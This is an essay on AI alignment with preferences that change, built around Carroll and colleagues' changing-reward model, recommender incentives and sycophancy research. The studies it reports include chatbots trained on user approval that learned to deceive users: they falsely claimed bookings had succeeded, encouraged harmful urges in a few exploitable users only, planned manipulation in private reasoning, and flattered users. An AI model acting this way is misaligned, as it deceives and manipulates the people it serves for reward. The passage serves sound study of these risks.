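# Preferences that change with AI assistance, and which of them alignment should serve

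## When a person's goals change while an AI helps with them

What a person wants often changes while an AI system is helping them, and sometimes the help itself causes the change. Most work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, assumes that those wants stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Whether the assistant helps or refuses, it disobeys one of her two instructions.

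Carroll and colleagues then change the story. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly urging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her bad eating, and Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did. The Alice who first asked for help might be horrified by this outcome and call it manipulation. Her later satisfaction is doubtful evidence that the assistant served her well, because the assistant partly produced it.

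### What it means to align a system with preferences

A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. It is narrower than a value, a lasting principle or concern by which a person judges many options. An AI system's alignment target is whatever it is supposed to serve, usually people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises this practice, which it sums up as the thesis that a system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell built a programme on a version of this thesis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about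 them. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, but that preference can depend on when the person is asked.

Nobody can write down a person's preferences in full, so engineers infer them from choices, a technique called reward learning. The reward is a number meant to represent how well an outcome satisfies the person, and the system is trained to maximise it. To infer rewards from choices, engineers need a model of how people choose. The most common one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticise, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the expected reward of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β set to 1, a person choosing between two options picks each half the time if their rewards are equal, the better one about 73%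 of the time if it is better by one unit, and about 88% of the time if it is better by two. Engineers use this model to find the rewards that best explain the person's recorded choices.

The model allows for mistakes but not for changes in preference. Suppose Alice orders salad ten times in January and a burger ten times in June, and the system fits one fixed reward function to all twenty orders. The best fit gives salad and burgers equal reward. This implies that Alice is indifferent between them and picks at random, which wasn't true in either month.

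Training on human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, has the same weakness. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they will favour, and developers then train the chatbot to score well on that model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this as arguably still the most common approach to alignment. It points out that the feedback is fixed when developers collect it, so the finished system works from a "static snapshot" while its users and the world change. The snapshot may not even reflect the user's own preferences, since the people who compare the responses are usually hired annotators. A personal assistant with a memory can keep its picture of the user up to date, but it then serves the recent Alice over the earlier one, though nobody has argued that it should.

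### Four ways in which wants change

Many apparent changes in a person's goals come from new information about how to achieve them. For example, a traveller who wants to arrive by ten asks an assistant to book the 8:15 train, learns that engineering works have closed the line, and asks for the bus instead. The traveller now prefers the bus but still wants to arrive by ten. Changes of this kind cause little trouble for alignment. An assistant that knew about the closure and booked the train anyway would follow the request but fail to get the traveller there on time.

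A change in a fundamental preference, one that a person does not hold merely as a means to something else, is different. For example, a lawyer who wanted a partnership more than free evenings may want the evenings more after having a child, even if she has learned nothing new about partnerships. Philosophers call some of these events transformative experiences, which teach people things they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about.

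Other preferences do not exist until something prompts them. A tenant with no view on the tone of an email to her landlord reads an assistant's draft and finds that she wants it to sound less apologetic. *DimSteer* (2026) starts from the observation that a writer may recognise a wish for a warmer or more direct message only after seeing the option. It presents a writing tool with adjustable controls for these qualities.

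Psychologists call these constructed preferences, and much of the evidence for them comes from gambling experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes one conducted at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Players considered two bets. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. When players had to choose a bet, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the second, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the first. Naming a price draws attention to the sums at stake, while choosing draws attention to the odds. If players already had a settled preference between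 the bets, both questions should have produced the same ranking.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a series of experiments to discredit the finding and, to their surprise, reproduced it. Later experiments eliminated the reversals, but only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Few people make everyday decisions, such as planning a holiday or writing to a landlord, under those conditions. Preferences can also depend on which options are available, as well as on how the question is asked. *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a collection edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, opens with the example of shoppers who might prefer a small television to a medium one, though many favour the medium one once a large one is added to the display.

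An AI assistant's questions, drafts and lists of options help shape the preferences it then records. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that eliciting a preference is already an intervention in how it forms. Slovic reports a similar argument from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, that a doctor who explains the options to a patient is helping to construct the patient's preferences, and ought to do so knowingly and without domination. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed a similar effect when people graded a language model's outputs. People needed criteria to grade by, but had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. As they went on, several added new criteria or reinterpreted old ones, sometimes to fit what the model tended to produce.

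Constructed preferences can be temporary. Simon and colleagues (2008) measured how people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, and found that the preferences had returned to their starting level a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An assistant that records everything its user seems to want while making a decision may therefore record many preferences that the user will soon no longer have.

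Finally, the assistant can cause the change. A man wants to learn the guitar, his assistant keeps steering him towards a piano course, and after three months he would rather play the piano. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference an AI system makes to how a person's preferences develop, compared with a do-nothing baseline in which the system takes no action. Influence in this sense need not be harmful or intended, and it covers far more than persuasion. The assistant that told the traveller about the engineering works influenced a preference, and so did the one whose draft set the tenant thinking about tone. Most people would welcome both. Alice's case is hard because the assistant's soothing is influence too, and the definition alone gives no reason to treat it differently.

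A system that sees only requests has trouble telling these changes apart. Carroll and colleagues explain that existing methods of reward learning combine beliefs, moods, hunger and biases into one estimate of what the person wants, so a user who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten can look like one who no longer likes it. Some apparent changes are hardly changes at all. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked some 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, over three to five sessions within about two weeks, and repeated the same six pairs of patients in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20% of the time, more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. Some participants seem to have moved to a simpler rule that considered fewer facts about the patients,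 while others' answers just fluctuated, perhaps with attention or the time of day. A well-aligned system would follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by tiredness, but it can't distinguish them from the choices alone.

### Whether anything but information ever changes

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economics should explain behaviour without supposing that basic tastes change. On their view, only people's information and circumstances change. Somebody who loved shoulder pads in 1985 and will not wear them now always wanted to stand out, and shoulder pads no longer achieve that. A heroin user has a constant desire for euphoria, but past use makes euphoria harder and harder to produce. If this were true of everyone, the problem of changing preferences would be smaller. The two Alices would disagree only about facts, and an assistant could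 look for the fixed preferences underneath, keep its user well informed and accept changes in the user's requests.

Many philosophers reject the view that people's deeper wants never change and only their beliefs do, for reasons that seem good. A theorist can always find some deeper want that stayed the same, even if it is only "pleasure", so the view can explain away any change and therefore explains very little. Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that redescribing every change as learning requires crediting people with beliefs and preferences about a far finer set of possibilities than a human mind plausibly holds. Some known causes of new wants, such as adolescence and addictive drugs, also don't work by teaching people anything. Even information can change whether people want something without teaching them anything about the thing itself. News of a friend's death, for example, may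 leave a sociable person with no taste for parties.

Stigler and Becker still offer a useful caution against concluding that someone's preferences have changed when a change in beliefs would explain the behavior. The distinction matters in Alice's case. If the assistant led her to believe that fast food is safer than it is, she is misinformed, and learning the truth might restore her old ranking. If she still knows the risks but no longer minds them, there is no error to correct, and somebody has to decide whether to serve her old preferences or her new ones. Carroll and colleagues accept that it would be strange to treat a mere change of belief as a change in what a person wants. But they doubt that any method will cleanly separate the two in practice, and I see no technique above that would.

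### How the question reached AI

Philosophers studied this problem long before AI assistants existed. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is named after the sailor who has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot act on what he will later want, which is roughly what Alice asks of her assistant. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examined adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) asked how much weight a person should give to past and future desires. Carroll and colleagues adapt its case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. They also take up a warning from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which brought the problem into AI, that a system built in the obvious way to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.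 Their 2024 paper supplied a formal model in which a person's reward function can change, including through the AI's actions. Kanwal and Tran have since gone further and proposed that alignment should mean governing how AI systems affect the way preferences form over time.

People who have thought about cases like Alice's give five main answers. An assistant could serve her initial preferences, those she held when the help began or when the system learned them, and keep refusing to order the fast food. It could serve the preferences she holds during or after the help, and place the order. It could try to work out what she would have preferred without its influence, and disregard any contentment that its own soothing produced. It could weigh the interests of the earlier and later Alice as if they were two people. Or it could adopt a standard for how preferences may change, and judge whether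 Alice came to her new view in an acceptable way rather than look for the right set of preferences to serve.

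## How training an assistant on approval can reward it for changing the user

A developer who never chooses among these five answers still builds one into the assistant, because training needs a score and every score reflects what somebody wanted at some time. Clicks, ratings and thumbs-up reflect what users want when they give them. A system trained to get as many as possible can satisfy its users or, as Russell warned, make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues' formal model shows when training rewards the system for changing its users.

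### The changing-reward model

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that makes a series of decisions. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. The system chooses actions using a rule called a policy. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon H, the number of future steps that count.

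The changing-reward model, or DR-MDP (dynamic reward Markov decision process), has five parts: ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

- S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions.
- Θ is the set of conditions of mind the person could be in. Each condition θ includes whatever affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person in condition θ assigns when action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Each θ has its own reward function.
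- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after action a. Because the action appears in this formula, the system can change the person as well as the world.

A person can also judge steps that take place while they are in a different condition. When Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, she is judging actions it will take after her preferences have changed. For every step, the model includes the judgements of both the earlier and the later Alice, and it leaves open which should count.

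Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole course of events turns the changing-reward model into an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies. This is much like dropping Θ, treating the person's condition as part of the state of the world, and writing a single reward function that depends on it. But an engineer who does this still has to choose the scoring rule, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates.

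### When no policy is best by every set of preferences

The choice of rule makes no difference when one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

In the paper's main example, Bob's AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or keeps him one if he already is. Doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob assigns +10 to each step where the system does nothing and −100 to each step where it shows him conspiracy theories, even when he already believes them. The converted Bob assigns −100 to doing nothing and +100 to showing them. Never showing them is therefore the best policy by the original Bob's preferences, while always showing them is best by the converted Bob's.

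Most people would side with the original Bob, but the payoffs alone don't justify that choice. Carroll and colleagues use the same payoffs in another example, where an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to work out. Diana hates the nudges when she is tired, but once they have energised her, she is glad of them and wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Here many people would side with the changed Diana, although some would call the nudging paternalistic. A scoring rule that uses only the structure and payoffs of the two cases must treat them alike, so anyone who wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana needs a reason from outside the model.

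### Scoring each moment by the preferences held at that moment

One natural rule scores every step by the preferences the person holds at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Here θₜ is the person's condition at step t. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) come close to this rule when they are rewarded for clicks, because people click on what interests them at the time.

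Suppose Bob starts with his original outlook. If the system does nothing for H steps, he scores each at +10, for a total of 10H. If it shows him conspiracies throughout, he scores the first step at −100. By the second step he has changed, and he scores that step and every later one at +100. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200.

| Steps (H) | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracies throughout |
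|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob earns 110 points less than leaving him alone in the first step but 90 more in each later step, so its total is higher from the third step on. Two tables in the paper's appendix imply an earlier threshold, but these payoffs do not support it. For any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, even though his initial self objects to every step.

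Nothing in reward learning guarantees that the original and converted Bobs' numbers are on the same scale, so numbers ten times larger don't show that the converted Bob gets ten times as much out of each step, or that converting him does him good. If the scale is open to dispute, the original Bob could block his conversion by reporting −1,000,000 instead of −100. The converted Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the dispute would never be settled.

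Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that moment can reward a system for influencing them even if they would rather it did nothing, both before and after being influenced. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially gives 5 to a step at which the system does nothing and 0 to one at which it influences them. Once influenced, they give 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the person scores both actions higher once influenced.

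Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that the pattern in Bob's case holds more widely. It covers cases with finitely many states and no chance events, in which the person starts in condition θ₀ and one particular action, taken in one particular state, switches them permanently to a condition θ_new. Bob's own case falls just outside the theorem, because he recovers if the system stops. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s with the person in condition θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s_new the state immediately after the switch, and Π₀ the set of policies that never cause it. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

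r̄(π, s_new, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all π₀ in Π₀. Then, at any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that is best by real-time reward causes the switch.

If a system could keep the changed person even slightly more satisfied, on average, than it could ever keep the original one, changing them is worthwhile over a long enough horizon, because the loss from making the change is fixed while the benefit grows with every step. The theorem gives no general figure for how long that horizon must be. It also describes the best possible policy, which actual training may never find. It applies to welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones, so a tutoring system that taught a pupil to enjoy algebra could meet the same condition.

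### Why short horizons do not solve the problem

If training over long horizons rewards systems for influencing users, developers could train them to look only a step or two ahead. Researchers disagreed about whether this would help, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Teaching someone a complicated idea may take many exchanges, so a system trained on single exchanges can't carry out such a plan during training. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss of reward, as in Bob's case. But it can include later losses, which make influence less rewarding.

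Clickbait illustrates the third effect. A recommender choosing between ordinary news and clickbait gets more reward from clickbait at first, but clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, and later rewards fall. A system that considers only the next step offers clickbait, while one that plans further ahead offers news. So even a system that ignores the future can be rewarded for behavior that changes its user. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that longer horizons could also reward a system for encouraging addiction, which takes too many steps for a short-sighted system to discover.

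No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues construct one case in which influence is impossible at a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile for the system from two to five, worthwhile from six to fifteen, and no longer worthwhile from sixteen onwards. In another, it is worthwhile only at odd horizons. They expect such endless alternation to be very rare in practice, but a developer who tests a system at one horizon can't assume the result holds at the next.

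It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively optimizing. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, picking the one it predicted would lead to the most viewing over the whole session. A company could deploy such a system, record how long people watch, retrain the predictions on those records and repeat. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that reinforcement learning over the whole session would have found. They add that real predictions are imperfect and audiences keep changing, so nobody knows how closely working recommenders approach this result.

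### Incentive and intention

These results concern incentives in Carroll and colleagues' sense. A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence when every policy that scores highest under it influences the person's preferences, even if only as a side effect. For example, suppose a rule rewards a system only for acting at random, and random suggestions happen to shift people's tastes. That rule creates an incentive for influence even though the system gets no reward for the shift.

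To intend to influence a person, a system would have to choose an action because of the effect it expected on them. Other researchers use "incentive" in a narrower sense that is closer to this, applying it only when a system would gain from controlling the person's preferences. They generally assume that side effects do less harm. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings, so their definition includes side effects. A person whose preferences have shifted may have the same complaint whether or not the shift was a side effect.

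An incentive may also exist without the system ever acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the system's score, revealed if the training method would lead a capable enough learner to the behaviour, and pursued if the system behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable, so the incentive to change readers is present, and whether it stays hidden depends on the training method.

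### Early experiments with recommenders and chatbots

Krueger and colleagues first tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current move, but having cooperated on the previous move adds a full point. A program trained to maximize only the current move's reward should defect every time, and programs given ordinary training did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of the programs now cooperated, giving up present reward for future reward, although the researchers had not changed the reward. Q-learning, another common method, failed the test in three of five runs even without population-based training.

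They then simulated a news recommender. Readers became more interested in any topic it placed at the top, and used the service more when the top story suited them better. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its readers' interests drifted faster and further. Compared with other recommenders of the same accuracy, those trained this way caused extra drift only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable systems responded to the incentive. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made, largely fixed the problem in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

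The simulated readers changed because the researchers had programmed them to. The experiment shows that a change in training method can expose a previously hidden incentive, but it gives no evidence about how much real readers' interests change.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took the question to chatbots. They started with a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that already had safety training. They then trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users, played by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

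- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for urges such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In a booking task, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim success or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea.
- In an advice task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
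- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

The researchers then made the therapy-style task more realistic, so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details of their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). Safeguards helped only partly. When a second model removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

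Only some of these behaviours involve changing what people want. A false report of a booking changes a belief, and encouraging somebody who already wants drugs exploits an existing desire. The advice task is the closest match to Bob's case, because undecided users come to choose the harmful option and then approve of the result. However, Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They had no real users, and their main results come from horizons of one or two steps. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The experiment therefore supports the warning that short-sighted systems can learn harmful influence, but leaves the prediction about long horizons untested.

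Williams and colleagues also let a chatbot trained on the therapy-style task write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning often included plans to manipulate the user, nearly always with the excuse that this was for the user's own good. These plans suggest that the manipulation was intentional, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to justify whatever earned reward, and they draw no firm conclusion about intention.

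### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

A large-scale case with real users followed within months. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

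OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

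The checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. That response measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so it was a poor way to detect that the model had become too good at winning approval.

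OpenAI's account supports the claim that rewarding approval can produce behaviour that the developer regards as bad for users. It does not isolate the cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and hedges its explanation with words like "may" and "likely". OpenAI also did not report whether any user's preferences changed during those few days. A model that agrees with angry people may make them angrier or may please them without changing them, and thumbs-up ratings look the same in both cases. Nothing in the account suggests that the model intended to change anyone.

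OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible response to a problem like clickbait, where the harm eventually lowers people's ratings. It protects people less in a case like Bob's, where the person becomes more satisfied after the change. By the logic of Theorem 1, rewarding a system for long-term satisfaction increases its incentive to change users in lasting ways.

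### Training results from 2025 and 2026

Meta has reported a deliberate attempt to train on users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. The team combined this model with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

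In a live test with randomly assigned users, a version that gave the heart prediction a small weight received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. A version with three times that weight received 28% more, and its tone became more positive and bubbly. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell more in the version with the heavier weight. When training rewarded hearts too strongly, the model also began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use hearts to close a conversation.

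Compared with a simulation, this is better evidence that training on approval changes what a chatbot does and how real people respond to it. But Han and colleagues counted reactions, and people may have given more hearts because they liked the replies more, because a warm goodbye invites a heart, or because the chatbot had changed what they wanted from it. The training would have rewarded a change in preferences only in the third case, and the test can't separate the three.

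El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off when they trained language models to win sales, votes and social media engagement from simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Disinformation mainly changes beliefs, so these results are more relevant to whether approval-seeking systems mislead people than to whether they change what people want.

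*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a theoretical account of one way in which training on human ratings can amplify sycophancy. The direction of the change depends on the covariance, measured before this training begins, between agreeing with the user's stated belief and scoring well on the learned reward. To a first approximation, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than other answers. If a proportion p of the model's answers agree and these score g points higher on average, the covariance is p(1 − p)g. This is positive whenever g is, so even a slight bias among raters can push the model towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues propose cancelling the effect by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

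Researchers disagree about how much this mechanism contributes in practice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting earlier findings. In one set of human ratings collected by Anthropic, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people favoured, and a comparison of 17 models found that alignment training amplified sycophancy. But a different study found sycophancy in models before any such training, though a later check failed to reproduce that result in OpenAI's models.

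Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often the models abandoned correct answers when a user objected, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice. Training on preferences between answers raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it, most of it from general text and from the example answers that taught them to follow instructions. The biggest later increase came after a further stage that rewarded answers with checkable solutions, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

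These results weaken any argument that treats a chatbot's sycophancy as proof that approval training caused it. They are less relevant to the incentive in Carroll and colleagues' model, because the open models learned from fixed collections of better and worse answers and could gain nothing by changing the people who had judged those answers. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, by contrast, was trained repeatedly on users' reactions to its own conversations. In the advice task, it could raise its later ratings by changing what the user chose to do.

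## The view that AI should serve the preferences a user already has

Training on approval goes wrong when an assistant can raise its score by changing what users want. One remedy is to find out users' preferences before the assistant can influence them, and to score it only on those preferences. Alice's assistant would then keep refusing to order fast food, and soothing her worries would not raise its score.

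### The case for the present user's authority

Adults generally have final authority over how they run their own lives, and only their present selves can exercise it. If an assistant set Alice's instructions aside because it expected her to want something else in six months, it would be replacing her decision with its forecast.

Some theories of practical reason support this view. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* describes a theory on which only a person's own desires give them reasons to act. If only present desires count, a taste that Alice may acquire next year gives her no reason to do anything today. Yonatan Shemmer argues that any desire that gives a person reasons also gives them a reason to keep it, because people's desires partly make them who they are and so give them reasons to stay that way. On this account, Alice has a reason both to act on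 her wish to eat well and to protect it.

People also protect their present wishes against their later selves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore any later order to release him. People do the same on a smaller scale when they give a friend their car keys before a party. Alice's instruction is a case of self-binding, and an assistant that always obeyed the latest request could not help her do this.

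Ulysses is an unusually favourable case, though. He knew how the song would affect him, the effect would end once the ship had passed, and giving in would have killed him. Alice doesn't know in January whether, if she asks for a burger in June, she will be acting on a craving or on a considered decision that she has been too strict with herself. Her authority over her own life may justify refusing the craving, but it is much less clear that it justifies overruling a considered decision.

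The last argument concerns safety. If developers fix the standard in advance, a user's later contentment doesn't increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues agree that this removes the direct incentive to change people's preferences, but they show that other incentives to influence people remain.

### Static and dynamic alignment

An assistant can serve "the preferences a user already has" in two ways. Under static alignment, it follows the preferences it recorded at the start. Under dynamic alignment, it keeps updating its record and serves whatever the user wants now. Both approaches lead to the same action on the day Alice gives her instruction, but in June a static assistant refuses to order the burger, while a dynamic one orders it.

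The arguments for the view support different versions of it. Self-binding requires a static assistant, at least for the instruction in question, because a dynamic one would untie Ulysses as soon as he asked. The argument from authority supports a dynamic assistant, because by June the later Alice is the present person and has as much authority as the earlier Alice did. By Shemmer's argument, she also has a reason to keep her new desires. The safety argument supports a static assistant, because the argument works only if the system can't change the standard developers use to score it.

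*Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* shows the risk of letting the standard for alignment change with the user's preferences. In this thought experiment, an AI system can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone, and it learns what they want from how they then behave. The person moderately avoids heroin if left alone, but desperately seeks more after a forced dose. A system that took this behaviour as a sign of what the person now wants would conclude that it should supply heroin, even though its own action had created the craving.

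A dynamic assistant could avoid planning such changes by considering only the current request, but short-sighted systems can still influence people, as clickbait does. If it instead tries to satisfy the preferences the user has at each moment over a long period, it follows the real-time rule, which rewards converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

### Scoring everything by the starting preferences

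In the changing-reward model, static alignment has a simple formula, which Carroll and colleagues call initial reward:

U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

This objective is the same as real-time reward, except that it uses the person's starting condition, θ₀, instead of their condition at each step, θₜ. It therefore evaluates everything that happens by the preferences the person had at the start, including events long after they have changed. Something close to this can arise when developers learn a user's preferences once, build a reward model from them, and then train a chatbot over long simulated conversations to score well on that model.

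Under the formula, a system that learned Bob's original preferences should never show him conspiracy theories. If it instead learned his preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to keep showing him the theories. If he later stopped believing them, its best policy would be to convert him again, whatever he then said he wanted. Updating the learned preferences from time to time might not help, because as long as the system keeps Bob converted, he will express the same preferences each time.

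Carroll and colleagues say a system causes lock-in when it keeps a person at earlier preferences that would otherwise have changed. Others had already used the term for whole societies. They give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Some philosophers regard blocking a legitimate change of mind as wrong in itself.

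A system can also actively work to lock in a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot cook together. The person's taste is a number between 0, for someone who enjoys only delivering plates of soup, and 1, for someone who enjoys only putting onions in the pot. Each onion they deliver moves the number halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. Suppose someone who starts at 0 wanders across the kitchen and considers bringing back an onion. Delivering it would move their taste to 0.5, after which they would want to spend more time on onions. By their original taste, that time would be better spent on plates. A robot scored by the original taste therefore does best to block the person from delivering the onion, even though the delivery would raise the team's score. This scoring gives the robot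 no incentive to make the person easier to please, but it does reward the robot for keeping them from discovering that they like something else.

### The poet who no longer wants to write

Scoring an AI system by the user's starting preferences can also reward it for changing them. In Carroll and colleagues' version of Parfit's poet example, Derek wants to be a poet even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he will no longer want to be one.

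The best policy by Derek's starting preferences is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him. This changes what he wants, because he can't achieve his ambition without losing it. He then scores every step at −10, for a total of −1,000 over a hundred steps. This would still be the best policy if he scored each step at −10,000, because the formula leaves out his later judgement. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the best policy by a person's starting preferences can be arbitrarily bad by the preferences they hold as they live through it.

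A defender could reply that Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so he had already accepted his unhappiness. This is a fair answer to the complaint that he is unhappy. But Derek has also stopped wanting to be a poet, and the assistant is still pushing him to be one. A dynamic assistant would let him stop once he disliked the life, but it could still have pushed him into it, because he wanted to be a poet at the time.

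In another of their examples, the harm comes from a modest goal. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original standard. But he now judges his situation by a new standard, and by that standard his score is −5, because he is still missing his target and now worries about his water intake.

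### A model of users whose assistants hold them back

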